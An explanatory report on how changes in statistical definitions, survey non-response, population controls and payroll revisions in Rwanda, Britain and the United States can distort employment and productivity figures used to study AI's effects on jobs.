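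The 1994 break has little effect on studies that compare the labour market before and after ChatGPT, since all of their data come from after 1994. It matters for comparisons of AI with earlier technologies, such as the office computers of the 1980s. A gradual loss of work would show up partly in the numbers of involuntary part-time workers and discouraged workers, and the redesign changed both measures substantially.

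### The 2013 definition of employment

The CPS redesign mostly changed how BLS applied a definition of employment. The 2013 international standard changed the definition itself, and in some countries its effect was many times larger than the redesign's. National statistical offices follow standards set by the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which meets under the International Labour Organization (ILO). The 1982 standard counted people as employed if they produced goods, even if only their own family consumed them. Growing maize only to feed one's children therefore counted as employment, although cooking it for them did not.

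The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) limits employment to work for pay or profit. It has separate categories for production for one's own household, unpaid trainee work and volunteer work. Farmers now count as employed if they intend their produce mainly for sale, even if they eat some of it. People who farm mainly to feed their families are not employed, even if they sell a surplus, unless they also do at least one hour of other paid work in the week.

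Under the old definition, people in poor countries who lost a paid job and fell back on a family plot still counted as employed, so employment figures barely changed in a recession. They could not count as unemployed even if they were looking hard for paid work. The new standard classes both growing food for the family and cooking it as work outside employment. This also addresses a long-standing complaint that statisticians gave unpaid work in the home a lower status.

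The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey August 2016* (2017) applied both definitions to the same people:

| Rwanda, August 2016, ages 16 and over | Old definition | 2013 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 76.0% | 50.6% |
| Share of adults employed | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 18.8% |
| Unemployment rate, urban areas | 11.9% | 16.4% |
| Unemployment rate, rural areas | 3.5% | 19.8% |
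| Agriculture's share of employment | 64.1% | 37.3% |

Under the new definition, about 2,026,000 people no longer counted as employed. About 361,000 of them were looking for paid work and available for it, so they counted as unemployed, and the other 1,665,000 fell outside the labour force. Reclassifying the 361,000 would alone have raised the unemployment rate from 5.3% to 12.5%, and the smaller labour force accounts for the rest of the increase to 18.8%. Unemployment, which had seemed to be mainly an urban problem, now appeared more common in the countryside.

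Rwanda could measure this effect with a single sample because its questionnaire recorded whether people farmed for sale or for the household, so statisticians could classify the same answers under either definition. This avoided the problem BLS had in 1993, when differences between two surveys looked like an effect of the questions.

### Men, women and the farming season

Many people saw only one of Rwanda's two sets of figures. International databases showed women's labor force participation falling from 84% in 2014 to 52% in 2019. In the World Bank's *Has women’s LFP rate in Rwanda fallen from 84% in 2014*, the economist Kathleen Beegle recounts that a colleague asked her what massive economic transformation had happened in Rwanda. Beegle suspected that the new definition explained the drop, though she had not traced the underlying data.

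The Rwandan figures suggest that she was largely right. According to Data2X's *Fulfilling the Promise of Better Data on Gender and Work* (2021), participation before the change was 84% for women and 83% for men, so the combined rate fell by about 33 points between 2014 and August 2016. Applying both definitions to the 2016 survey shows that the new one accounts for about 25 of these points. The remaining eight or so must come from real change or from differences between the 2016 survey and the 2014 one, which was a survey of living conditions.

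Data2X, which campaigns for better statistics on women, found that the new definition generally lowered women's participation more than men's in the countries it studied. But its comparisons also rely on different surveys from different years. Gaddis, Oseni and colleagues (2022), in *Who Is Employed?*, avoided this problem by applying both definitions to the same respondents in Nigeria and Malawi:

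| Share of adults employed | Old definition | 2013 definition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, rural men | 61.7% | 44.0% | −17.7 |
| Nigeria, rural women | 52.8% | 41.1% | −11.7 |
| Nigeria, urban men | 56.9% | 54.2% | −2.7 |
| Nigeria, urban women | 52.8% | 50.8% | −2.0 |
| Malawi, rural men | 68.7% | 56.3% | −12.4 |
| Malawi, rural women | 60.8% | 41.7% | −19.1 |
| Malawi, urban men | 66.7% | 64.2% | −2.5 |
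| Malawi, urban women | 44.2% | 40.1% | −4.1 |

Under the new definition, the gap between men's and women's employment nearly doubled in rural Malawi, from about 8 points to 15, but shrank in rural Nigeria from 9 points to 3. Nigerian women are more likely than men to farm for the household, but many also run small businesses, and an hour a week of that work is enough for them to still count as employed. The effect on women therefore depends on what other work they do. The true effects are probably somewhat larger than those in the table, because respondents in Malawi were asked only about crops, so Gaddis and colleagues had to assume that all livestock was for sale.

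The new definition also makes measured employment depend more on the time of year. In Nigeria, the share of farmers who said they were producing mainly for sale rose from 30% at the start of the growing season to 41% at the end. In two districts of Malawi, it rose from 30% to 50%, though that sample had only 169 people. The Malawian farmers had mostly moved from growing maize, which they eat, to tending animals such as goats, which they sell.

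Rwanda shows similar swings. The Ministry of Public Service and Labour's *Rwanda Labour Force Survey, 2017* reports that agriculture's share of employment in February 2017 was 68% under the old definition and 45.9% under the new one. Six months earlier, the shares were 64.1% and 37.3%. The share rose by about four points under the old definition and nearly nine under the new one, so splicing the two series using the gap from either month would give the wrong figure for the other.

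### A productivity boom on paper

Under the new definition, employment no longer includes people who grow food for their own households, but GDP still includes that food. GDP per employed person therefore includes these growers' output but not their labour, and Gaddis and colleagues warn that it could severely overstate productivity.

The Rwandan survey indicates how large the error can be. The new definition cut the number of employed people from about 4.73 million to 2.70 million, so output per worker would be 75% higher with the same GDP. In agriculture, employment fell from about 3.03 million to 1.01 million, so output per worker would triple. Measuring output per hour instead reduces the error but doesn't remove it. People still counted as employed worked an average of 40 hours a week, compared with 36.4 under the old definition, so output per hour would rise by about 59%.

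Rapid mechanisation would also shrink the farm workforce and sharply raise output per worker. An analyst who found these figures in an international database without the footnote could reasonably conclude that machines had transformed Rwandan farming in two years.

A new definition can also disrupt government planning. Laos's development plan had a target of 64% of employment in agriculture. Data2X reports that after the country's statistics office adopted the new standard, the National Assembly reset that target to 39% and raised the services target from 24% to 44%. The change was controversial, and many officials were unsure how to apply it.

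Walsh, a statistician at the ILO, argues that the break in series is necessary to bring employment figures closer to what policymakers need. That seems right for unemployment, since the old figure for rural Rwanda left out several hundred thousand people who wanted paid work, but it is a weaker argument for abandoning the old series. Gaddis and colleagues recommend that statistical offices consider publishing a parallel series that matches the national accounts, and Rwanda's experience suggests that this costs little if the survey includes the right questions.

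Countries have also adopted the standard at different times. Gaddis and colleagues count 13 countries, out of 48 in sub-Saharan Africa, that adopted it between 2016 and 2019, so comparisons between neighbours may mix two definitions. The change makes little difference in some countries. Data2X found almost no effect in Myanmar, and Walsh notes that some countries' surveys may already have covered only work for pay or profit.

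### Counting contractors

For richer countries, distinguishing employees from self-employed people is a more pressing problem. In the CPS, both count as employed, so a company can replace permanent jobs with occasional contract work without changing the headline figures.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts independent contractors in an occasional supplement to the Current Population Survey. *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) put their number at 11.9 million in July 2023, or 7.4% of employed people. BLS put the share at 6.7% in 1995, 7.4% in 2005 and 6.9% in 2017. These figures show no lasting rise in contracting, but there are few of them. BLS did not run the supplement between 2005 and 2017, when apps for hiring drivers and couriers spread, and the latest round came only eight months after ChatGPT's release. The early rounds took place in February and the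 last two in May and July, so seasonal work may also affect the comparison.

Other counts are far higher. Research by MBO Partners, a company that serves independent workers, found that 27.7 million Americans worked full-time as independents in 2024 and another 42 million did gig work for extra income, roughly 70 million in total. Cunningham (2026) cites these figures, writing for Deel, which sells software for hiring and paying contractors. Both companies have a commercial interest in a large number, but much of the difference comes from what each source counts.

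The BLS headline figure covers only a person's sole or main job. A teacher who drives for a ride-hailing app on weekends counts as an employee in that figure but as an independent worker in the broader total. This especially affects platform work, which people can easily do for a few hours alongside another job. The 2023 supplement reported second jobs separately, so adding them to the headline figure would narrow the gap between the two without changing the definition of a contractor.

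Another problem with the official count is that it relies on workers to describe their own arrangements correctly, as the Gig Economy Data Hub's *Contingent Worker Supplement* points out. A courier who works for one company every day may well tell an interviewer that the company is their employer, even if it isn't under their contract. Correcting the errors found through follow-up questions nearly doubles the share of workers who are independent contractors on their main job, to about 15%. These errors are more common among young people, people with several jobs and people who work few hours, the groups most likely to do platform work.

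The totals of 7.4%, 15% and 70 million therefore measure different quantities, and arranging them by date would create the appearance of a boom in contracting that no single source shows. The official supplement is the best guide to the trend, as long as people misdescribe their jobs about as often in each round. If platform work makes this mistake more common, the official share could stay flat while the true share rose.

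### When work shrinks but jobs remain

Suppose a company employs 100 translators for 40 hours a week each, and AI takes over 40% of the work. The company could cut jobs, turn its employees into contractors or shorten everyone's week. In each case it buys 2,400 hours of labour a week where it used to buy 4,000, but the official figures would look very different:

| Response | Employed in the CPS | Unemployed | Jobs on the payroll | Weekly hours |
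|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 40 people lose their jobs and look for work | 60 | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| All become contractors working 24 hours | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 |
| All remain employees working 24 hours | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2,400 |

If the company cuts jobs, every measure shows the loss. If it switches to contractors, the payroll count falls by 100 while CPS employment stays the same, a difference that would look like an error in one of them. If it shortens the working week, neither count changes. The one-hour rule ensures this in the CPS. The rule is meant to capture casual and part-time work, but it makes employment a poor measure of how much work people have.

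Hours worked are the natural alternative, but two of the sources that BLS combines to estimate them can both miss contractors. The survey of employers leaves contractors out because they are not on a payroll, and the hours of the self-employed may also leave out a contractor whom the CPS mistakenly records as an employee. If both sources missed all 100 translators, the total would omit the 2,400 hours they still worked. With output unchanged, measured productivity would rise by more than actual productivity.

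The count of people working part-time for economic reasons would include many of the translators working short weeks, if they wanted full-time work and were available for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 29.3% of contractors worked part-time in July 2023, compared with 15.1% of workers in traditional arrangements. The 2013 standard has a similar measure, time-related underemployment, which covers employed people who want more hours and are available to work them. In Rwanda in 2016, it covered 848,500 people, nearly a third of everyone the new definition still counted as employed.

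## The decline of the UK Labour Force Survey

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Labour Force Survey (LFS), the main source for Britain's rates of employment, unemployment and inactivity (being outside the labour force). Britain's employment figures became inaccurate because the mix of people answering the survey changed, which is a form of measurement error. The definition of employment stayed the same, unlike in Rwanda, where employment figures fell because statisticians adopted a new definition.

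### How the survey lost its respondents

The LFS asks each household to take part five times, once a quarter. The response rate fell from 39% of invited households in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to *Get Britain's Stats Working* (Corlett, 2024), from the Resolution Foundation think tank. At the low point only 8% completed the fifth interview. The rate had been falling since long before the pandemic (it was 74% in 1998), but the pandemic made the decline much worse. *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (Curtis, 2026) explains that ONS largely replaced face-to-face interviews with telephone calls, which people are much less likely to answer. US response rates have fallen too.

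In October 2023 ONS suspended its LFS estimates. It has since raised payments to respondents, hired more interviewers and resumed in-person visits. According to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026), the dataset for April to June 2026 held 81,193 records, including some that ONS filled in from earlier interviews. That is only about 3% fewer than in late 2019, but the response rate was 23.4%, far below its 2019 level. ONS has rebuilt the sample mostly by approaching more households, which makes the estimates less erratic but doesn't by itself make respondents more representative.

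### Why weighting did not correct it

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who answer resemble those who don't. ONS corrects for some differences by weighting the responses. If young men in London are half as likely to respond as other people, each young male respondent there counts double. The weights cover characteristics such as age, sex and region, but they can't correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents who share all of these characteristics.

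Suppose a group of 100,000 people of the same age, sex and region includes 60,000 with jobs. If 12.8% of those with jobs respond and 13.4% of those without, the survey reaches 7,680 workers and 5,360 others, and the measured employment rate is 58.9% instead of 60%. Weighting multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the error remains. In general:

measured rate = (E × a) ÷ (E × a + (1 − E) × b)

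Here E is the true employment rate, a is the response rate of people with jobs and b is that of people without. For a given E, the error depends on the ratio of a to b. With response rates of 38.8% and 39.4%, the same gap of 0.6 points would have produced a measured rate of 59.6%, an error about a third as large. A survey with a low response rate is therefore much more sensitive to small differences in who answers. Interviewing ten times as many people at the same response rates would not change this error.

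The LFS had particular difficulty measuring employment among recent immigrants. Corlett compared employment growth in the LFS with job growth in payroll records between early 2020 and late 2023, and found that non-EU nationals accounted for 41% of the gap, although they held only 7% of payroll jobs at the start.

### Rebuilding employment from tax records

British employers report each payment of wages to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), when they make it. Statisticians call these records Real Time Information, or RTI. Corlett used them to estimate the employment rate almost without the LFS:

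employment rate = (people on payrolls + self-employed people not on payrolls) ÷ adults in private households

HMRC's self-employment figures show how many self-employed people also earn wages, so Corlett could avoid counting them twice. He made small adjustments for workers whom only one of the sources covers, such as temporary foreign residents and people with undeclared jobs. He took the number of adults from official population estimates.

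Corlett's estimate closely matched the LFS from 2015 to early 2020, but the two then diverged. Between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2024, the employment rate fell by 1.2 percentage points in the LFS and by 0.1 points in Corlett's estimate. The LFS had understated employment growth by 930,000 people. That gap shrinks to 640,000 if the LFS uses the same newer population figures, so nearly a third of it came from outdated population controls and the rest probably came from who responded to the survey.

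Corlett's estimate also has weaknesses. HMRC's self-employment figures stopped at 2022-23, so he assumed no change afterwards. He tested the result by adding 100,000 people to the population and removing 200,000 workers, which closed less than half of the gap. For the population figures alone to explain the whole gap, they would have to be wrong by more than a million adults so soon after a census.

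Better support came in June 2025, when a Resolution Foundation presentation, *Why do LFS employment trends disagree with administrative data?*, showed that the two series agreed before the pandemic and again in 2025, but not from 2021 to 2024. If the tax-based method had been counting a growing number of people it shouldn't, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to close just as the LFS improved. The presentation also cited a discrepancy in disability benefits, where the number of recipients rose by 38% in the LFS between 2019 and 2022 but by 22% in the benefit records.

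ONS has since tested the idea by linking individual LFS respondents to their payroll records. *Investigating non-response to the Labour Force Survey using administrative data* (September 2026) found that the survey included too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, report that correcting for this would raise the employment rate by 0.8 percentage points at the start of 2024 and barely change it in 2025. ONS's estimate of the bias is smaller than the Resolution Foundation's because linking individuals allows for differences in what the survey and the tax records cover. ONS describes the work as a proof of concept and has not revised the official figures.

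Because the bias changed direction, no fixed ratio or difference can make LFS figures for 2019 and 2023 comparable. The survey was undercounting workers when ChatGPT was released, and the undercount began to shrink in 2024. A study that used the LFS to compare employment before and after ChatGPT could therefore show a fall in employment caused partly by non-response, then a recovery caused partly by better interviewing.

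### The rise in inactivity

The LFS classes everyone who isn't employed as either unemployed or inactive, so undercounting workers inflates one or both of those groups. In the survey, inactivity among people aged 16 and over rose by one percentage point between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2024, and British politicians spent several years debating why so many people had left the labour force. Corlett estimated that the rise was 0.1 points.

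That result depends on how he divided the missing workers. Tax records show who has a job but not whether the others are looking for one, so he kept the LFS ratio of about 14 inactive people to each unemployed person. This gives an unemployment rate of 3.9% instead of 4.3%. Taking half the missing workers from the unemployed would leave some rise in inactivity, but would imply that unemployment fell to 2.6% in 2022, well below any other rate in records going back to 1971. ONS's linked data also point to a smaller rise in inactivity and a much smaller effect on unemployment.

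The increase in long-term sickness was probably real, even if the increase in total inactivity was not. The Resolution Foundation's *Policy makers need to focus on forgotten driver of Britain's jobs downturn* (2025) reports that by December 2025, inactivity for health reasons was 1.2 percentage points higher than in January 2020, but inactivity for family reasons was 1.0 points lower and early retirement 0.4 points lower. Overall inactivity among people of working age was 20.5%, slightly below its 2019 average of 20.8%. The employment rate was still a percentage point below its pre-pandemic level, and the Foundation attributed the whole fall to unemployment. Illness and a shortage of jobs call for different policies, and only a shortage of jobs closely resembles an effect AI might have.

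### Output per worker and output per hour

When the survey undercounts workers, output per worker looks too high. Corlett pointed out in 2024 that if his employment figures were right and GDP was not revised, British productivity growth since 2019 was even weaker than published, and possibly zero.

As the survey improved, the error in productivity growth reversed. Better interviewing found workers who had been there all along, so employment seemed to grow too fast and productivity too slowly. Over the six quarters to early 2026 the LFS showed 377,000 more employees, while payroll records showed 133,000 fewer, as Du (2026), in *The boom in the denominator*, notes. The choice of source decided whether Britain had a productivity revival:

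| Growth in productivity | Using the LFS | Using payroll records |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 2024 Q3 to 2026 Q2 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Output per worker, year to 2026 Q2 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Output per hour, year to 2026 Q2 | −0.2% | 0.7% |

The first row comes from *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026), and the others come from Du. In June 2026, the ONS advised people to use the payroll-based measure (Heys, 2026, *How the ONS measures productivity*).

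The payroll-based measure still relied on the LFS for the self-employed and for hours. Payroll records don't show how long people work, and HMRC has dropped a plan to make employers report it. ONS therefore multiplied the payroll-based number of workers by average hours from the LFS. Those averages had a separate, older problem: they were based on hours that respondents reported themselves, and they overstated hours by a growing amount over the years.

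In September 2026 ONS published estimates using a new method, which calculates hours worked from usual hours, overtime and leave, using several sources. It became the headline measure on 17 November. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that output per hour grew by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, not the 0.7% previously published. Britain's slow productivity growth after the financial crisis had been one of the main puzzles in its economic policy. Errors in measuring hours explain a sizeable part of it, but not all.

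The effect on recent years is just as large. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) puts output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 at 8.8% above its 2019 level under the new method and 3.4% under the old one. Both methods use the same output figure, which grew by 7.9%. Hours fell by 0.9% under the new method, while the old productivity figure implies that they rose by about 4.4%. Comparing an old productivity figure from early 2026 with a new one from November would therefore show a sudden acceleration, when many people expect AI to produce one. ONS has recalculated the national series back to 1997, so there is no need to mix the two methods.

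Even when measured on a consistent series, productivity growth of 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 is not by itself evidence of an AI effect. Du, writing before the new measure came out, cites a Resolution Foundation estimate that 77% of the recent improvement in productivity growth came from slower growth in hours. This could be caused by firms replacing staff with software, or by weak firms closing and their workers moving to stronger ones, which raises the average without making any firm more productive. More British firms closed than opened in 2024, for the second year running.

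A breakdown by industry would help, but the ONS doesn't expect to publish one on the new basis until spring 2027. In *From data to knowledge*, Aubrey (2026) made his own by combining payroll and LFS data. He found that much of the growth since 2019 came from the public sector's larger share of the workforce and rising relative prices, but that private firms contributed more than half of the growth in the year to early 2026. His method assumes that second jobs, self-employment and unpaid work are spread proportionally across industries, so his estimates indicate a rough direction at best.

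### The replacement survey

ONS's long-term solution is to replace the LFS with the Transformed Labour Force Survey (TLFS). People complete the TLFS online where possible, and interviewers follow up some of those who don't. ONS has run it alongside the LFS since February 2022. In November 2023, ONS still aimed to switch in March 2024 (ONS, 2023). It later moved the target to November 2026 (City AM, *Stats body aims to publish key jobs data in late 2026*) and has now moved it again.

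After a formal assessment with users of the statistics in July 2026, McKeown and Lambert (2026) announced in August, in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, that the survey was not ready. ONS will assess it again in July 2027 and, if the evidence is good enough, switch to it in November 2027. One unsolved problem is how to record industry and occupation accurately when people describe their own jobs online. This may matter more for studies of AI than the headline employment rate, since they usually compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI.

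By November 2027 the parallel run would have lasted nearly six years, compared with 18 months for the American one in the 1990s. It is less informative than its length suggests because ONS kept redesigning the new survey. The most recent changes came in April 2026, so the version that goes live may overlap with the LFS for only about 19 months. ONS also began a separate "cross-over" survey in July 2025 to measure how the switch will affect the figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report of progress with recommendations* (2026) noted in April that ONS had not yet published that survey's results.

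Running both surveys has also damaged the LFS, which ONS still depends on. McKeown and Lambert accept that the parallel run affects the quality of both surveys and takes resources from other statistics, though they give no total cost. M, James and Tabahriti (2026) reported for Reuters that ONS assigned too many telephone interviewers to the TLFS in May and early June 2026. The LFS lost about 1,200 household interviews, a drop of around 19% according to AJ Bell's *ONS admits fresh error impacting upcoming UK jobs data*.

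ONS (2026) found that the error had a minimal effect on the main employment figures but a small, noticeable one on average hours. Du reports that without the error, output per hour would have grown by 0.6% in the year to the second quarter instead of 0.7%. The difference is small, but it affected the payroll-based measure that ONS was recommending because of the LFS's problems.

The two surveys share a limited pool of interviewers, so, as in the American parallel run, some of the difference between their results may come from staffing rather than the questions.

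### The benefit count

An earlier British unemployment statistic used administrative records instead of a survey, so changes to government rules could alter it. Until 1982 the headline figure counted people registered with the government's employment services as looking for work. That year the government began counting only people who claimed unemployment-related benefits. In 1983 it stopped requiring many older men to report regularly as available for work, and in 1988 it withdrew benefits from most 16- and 17-year-olds. These changes lowered the count without anyone finding a job, and critics accused ministers of hiding unemployment.

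The benefit count still depends on the benefit rules. Corlett notes that it was below the survey-based unemployment rate from 1971 until 2019, because many people looking for work don't claim benefits. It has been higher since 2020, probably because Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, also requires some people with poorly paid jobs to look for better ones. In Northern Ireland in 2024, 2% of the workforce were unemployed according to the survey, but 4.3% were in the benefit count.

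The LFS kept the same definition of unemployment for decades but lost respondents. Counting benefit claimants avoids the problem of non-response, but any change in entitlement can alter the count. In November 2026 the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6% while the number of benefit claimants rose. Curtis adds that payroll records showed 32,000 fewer employees over the same three months. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave it unclear whether the labour market was improving.

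### Studying AI and jobs without the LFS

Researchers who want to know whether AI is affecting British jobs have several alternatives to the LFS, none of which covers the same ground:

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Nearly all employees, every month, by age and industry | The self-employed, hours and occupation |
| Workforce Jobs, a survey of employers | Jobs by industry | People, since someone with two jobs counts twice |
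| Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings | Employees' pay, hours and occupation | The self-employed, and changes within the year |
| Online job advertisements | Early signs of hiring, with detailed job descriptions | Posts filled without an advertisement, and people losing jobs |

The earnings survey is the most suitable source in the table for studying AI because it records occupation. But Forth found that it under-represents jobs in small, young private firms even after weighting, and that some employees drop out between years with no official correction for the loss. New firms may well use AI differently from old ones, so under-representing them could bias estimates of AI's effects. ONS is also building a dataset that links workers to their employers, which should show hiring and departures at each firm. If researchers could add reliable data on which firms use AI, the linked dataset would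 be better for such studies than any source in the table.

Payroll records are the most reliable guide to the number of employees, but when employees become freelancers, the records show this as lost jobs. Tax rules can also affect payroll figures, much as benefit rules affect the claimant count. For example, a rule that moved contractors onto payrolls would increase the number of employees without creating any work.

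Payroll records also don't include occupation, which is a serious limitation. The Resolution Foundation reported that the number of 18- to 24-year-olds on payrolls fell by 1.0% in the 14 months to September 2025, compared with 0.2% for people aged 25 to 49. People would expect this pattern if AI were taking over junior office work. But young people also suffered most after the financial crisis and during the pandemic, and employers' payroll taxes rose in April 2025. Payroll records can't show whether the missing jobs were for trainee analysts or for bar staff. They do show that employment in hotels and restaurants fell by 2.8% in the year to July 2026, compared with 0.3% across the economy, and higher labour costs are a more likely cause of that fall than AI.

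## Population and payroll corrections in the United States, 2025-26

Outdated population estimates caused nearly a third of the gap between Britain's Labour Force Survey and its tax records. The American household survey, the CPS, had a similar problem, which BLS corrected in March 2026. In February 2026, BLS had removed nearly 900,000 jobs from its separate count of payrolls. The payroll figures started an argument about whether AI had begun to raise American productivity, although neither correction changed a definition or reflected anything new in the labour market.

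### New weights for the household survey

Each person in the CPS sample represents a few thousand others, and the Census Bureau calculates that number in stages. Someone at an address with a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection starts with a weight of 2,000. The Bureau then raises the weights of households that took part, to make up for similar ones that didn't. Lastly, it scales the weights so the sample matches the population controls. These cover combinations of age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity, according to BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026).

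Suppose a sample includes 100 men aged 25 to 54, of whom 90 are in the labour force, and 100 women aged 65 and over, of whom 16 are. If the population controls put each group at 250,000, each respondent represents 2,500 people and the labour force is 265,000, or 53.0% of the population. New controls of 240,000 men and 260,000 women change the weights to 2,400 and 2,600. The labour force falls to 257,600 and the participation rate to 51.5%, although the total population and the survey answers are unchanged.

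The January 2026 controls did this on a national scale. The Census Bureau had been taking population totals from the 2020 census but age, sex and race from other sources. It now took those details from the census too, which meant fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and more women, particularly aged 65 and over. The new controls also allowed for a drop in net immigration. BLS reweighted its December 2025 data to show the difference:

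| December 2025 (people in thousands) | Old controls | New controls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 274,816 | 274,585 | −231 |
| Labour force | 170,723 | 169,306 | −1,417 |
| Employed | 163,720 | 162,288 | −1,432 |
| Unemployed | 7,003 | 7,018 | +15 |
| Outside the labour force | 104,094 | 105,279 | +1,185 |
| Participation rate | 62.1% | 61.7% | −0.4 points |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.0 |

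Very little of the fall in the labour force came from the reduction in population. Losing 231,000 people at a participation rate of 62.1% would have cut the labour force by about 143,000, and the shift from men to women would have cut it by about the same amount. The other 1.1 million, roughly four-fifths of the fall, came from changes in the composition of each sex, mainly by age. The unemployment rate hardly moved because the number of unemployed people barely changed and the labour force shrank by less than 1%.

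### The step between December and January

As usual, BLS did not revise the figures for December 2025 or earlier. This keeps published figures stable, but it puts the correction for an error dating back as far as April 2020 into a single month. The official series therefore shows employment falling by about 1.4 million and the labour force by 1.2 million between December and January, in addition to any real change. Unemployment doesn't rise to match, so someone looking for signs of AI's impact could easily conclude that displaced workers had stopped looking for work.

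The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed the new population controls by a month, so BLS first published January's figures with the old weights and revised them in March. A version of the chart drawn in February would therefore not show the large step that appears in the revised data.

Comparisons between racial groups are even less reliable. The new controls lowered the estimated white population by 5.6 million and substantially raised the estimates for Asian people and for people in other groups, including those of two or more races. They also lowered the estimated number of employed white people by 4.7 million and raised that of employed Asian people by 0.9 million.

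The reweighted December figure of 61.7% can be compared directly with January's. Comparing 2022 with 2026 is harder because it requires knowing when the error arose. If the old controls had overstated participation by 0.4 points ever since April 2020, the published trend up to December 2025 would be right and only the level would be wrong. If the error had built up evenly, a little over 0.2 points would have arisen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a fall of that size would be missing from the published series.

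BLS produces an experimental series that spreads the population adjustments back to April 2020 according to their size in each period, which replaces the step in the official series with a more gradual change. BLS updated the series in April 2026, according to its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* (2026). The experimental series is better than the official one for studying participation before and after ChatGPT, but it corrects only the population estimates, not any bias in who answers the survey.

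### The month without a household survey

The official series also has a gap shortly before the step. Because of the 43-day government shutdown, interviewers did not conduct the CPS in October 2025, so there is no official unemployment or participation rate for that month. BLS decided not to collect the answers later, because the survey asks what people did in one particular week and they may not remember it accurately. Employers keep payroll records, so they could still report October's figures late for the payroll survey.

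Drawing a straight line from September to November assumes that nothing unusual happened in October, which is doubtful because the government shutdown had furloughed many federal employees. The gap also affects research that follows individuals. The CPS interviews the same household for four months in a row, so researchers can normally measure how many people moved from work to unemployment or out of the labour force. Without October's data, they can't measure those moves between September and October or between October and November. The shutdown also fell between the old and new versions of the Census Bureau's question on AI use, so two of the main sources on AI and jobs have a break or a gap in the same few weeks.

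### Counting payroll jobs

The monthly jobs figure comes from a different survey, which asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* puts the sample at about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. These employers account for about 26% of American employment, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026).

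BLS calculates how much employment changed among employers that reported in both the current and previous months, and applies that change to the previous month's total. A sample can't immediately include new firms, and a firm that has closed usually stops replying, so BLS adds a modelled estimate for openings and closures. Because each month's total builds on the last, small errors can accumulate.

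Once a year, in the benchmark revision, BLS compares its payroll estimate with a count from the unemployment insurance records that employers file with the states, which cover about 97% of employment. BLS sets the total for the previous March to that count, spreads the difference over the 11 months before it, and recalculates the nine months after. Including the ordinary monthly revisions, BLS revises each figure at least four times. GAO gives the example of July 2023, for which BLS first estimated job growth at 187,000, then revised it to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

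The revision for March 2025 was unusually large. In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overcounted jobs by 911,000, or 0.6% of the total, compared with an average error of 0.2% over ten years. The final figure, published in February 2026, was 862,000, or 898,000 after seasonal adjustment, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The final revision for March 2024 had lowered the count by 598,000, according to Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*.

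The next benchmark revision looks much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the survey overcounted total jobs in March 2026 by 79,000, with the final figure due in February 2027. But the survey undercounted jobs in the information sector, which includes software publishing, by 87,000, or 3%, the largest upward percentage revision of any major sector. Anyone looking for signs of AI in that sector's monthly figures would probably have seen a weaker job market than there was.

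The radio station's report attributes the large revisions since the pandemic to problems with the statistical model and low response rates. GAO found that response rates had fallen over the past decade in both the payroll and household surveys. Studies by agency staff found that lower response had only limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey. BLS has not released its assessments of the payroll survey, partly because it had trouble linking the survey to more complete records. It has begun a new study.

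BLS corrects the payroll survey every year against a fuller count of jobs, but it has no comparable check on unemployment in the household survey (CPS), because no administrative record shows who is looking for work. A bias like the one in Britain's LFS could last for years in the CPS before anyone measured it. To raise response rates, BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let people answer the CPS online from 2027, though officials told GAO that funding constraints may delay this.

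### From missing jobs to a productivity boom

Hours worked come mainly from the payroll survey, so a benchmark revision that removes jobs also removes hours but leaves output unchanged. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026) shows the effect on the third quarter of 2025. Output had grown at an annual rate of 5.4%. BLS lowered its estimate of growth in hours from 0.5% to 0.2%, which raised estimated productivity growth from 4.9% to 5.2%.

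Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in the Financial Times in February that the revised jobs data pointed to faster productivity growth (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The revision cut job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. He called strong output with much less labour "the hallmark of productivity growth", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Where's The Evidence That AI Increases Productivity?* He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

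Brynjolfsson attributed the change to AI. In his account, firms spend years investing in a new technology and reorganising around it before the gains show up in output, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, and the US was entering a "harvest phase". He cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the conclusion but does not affect the arithmetic.

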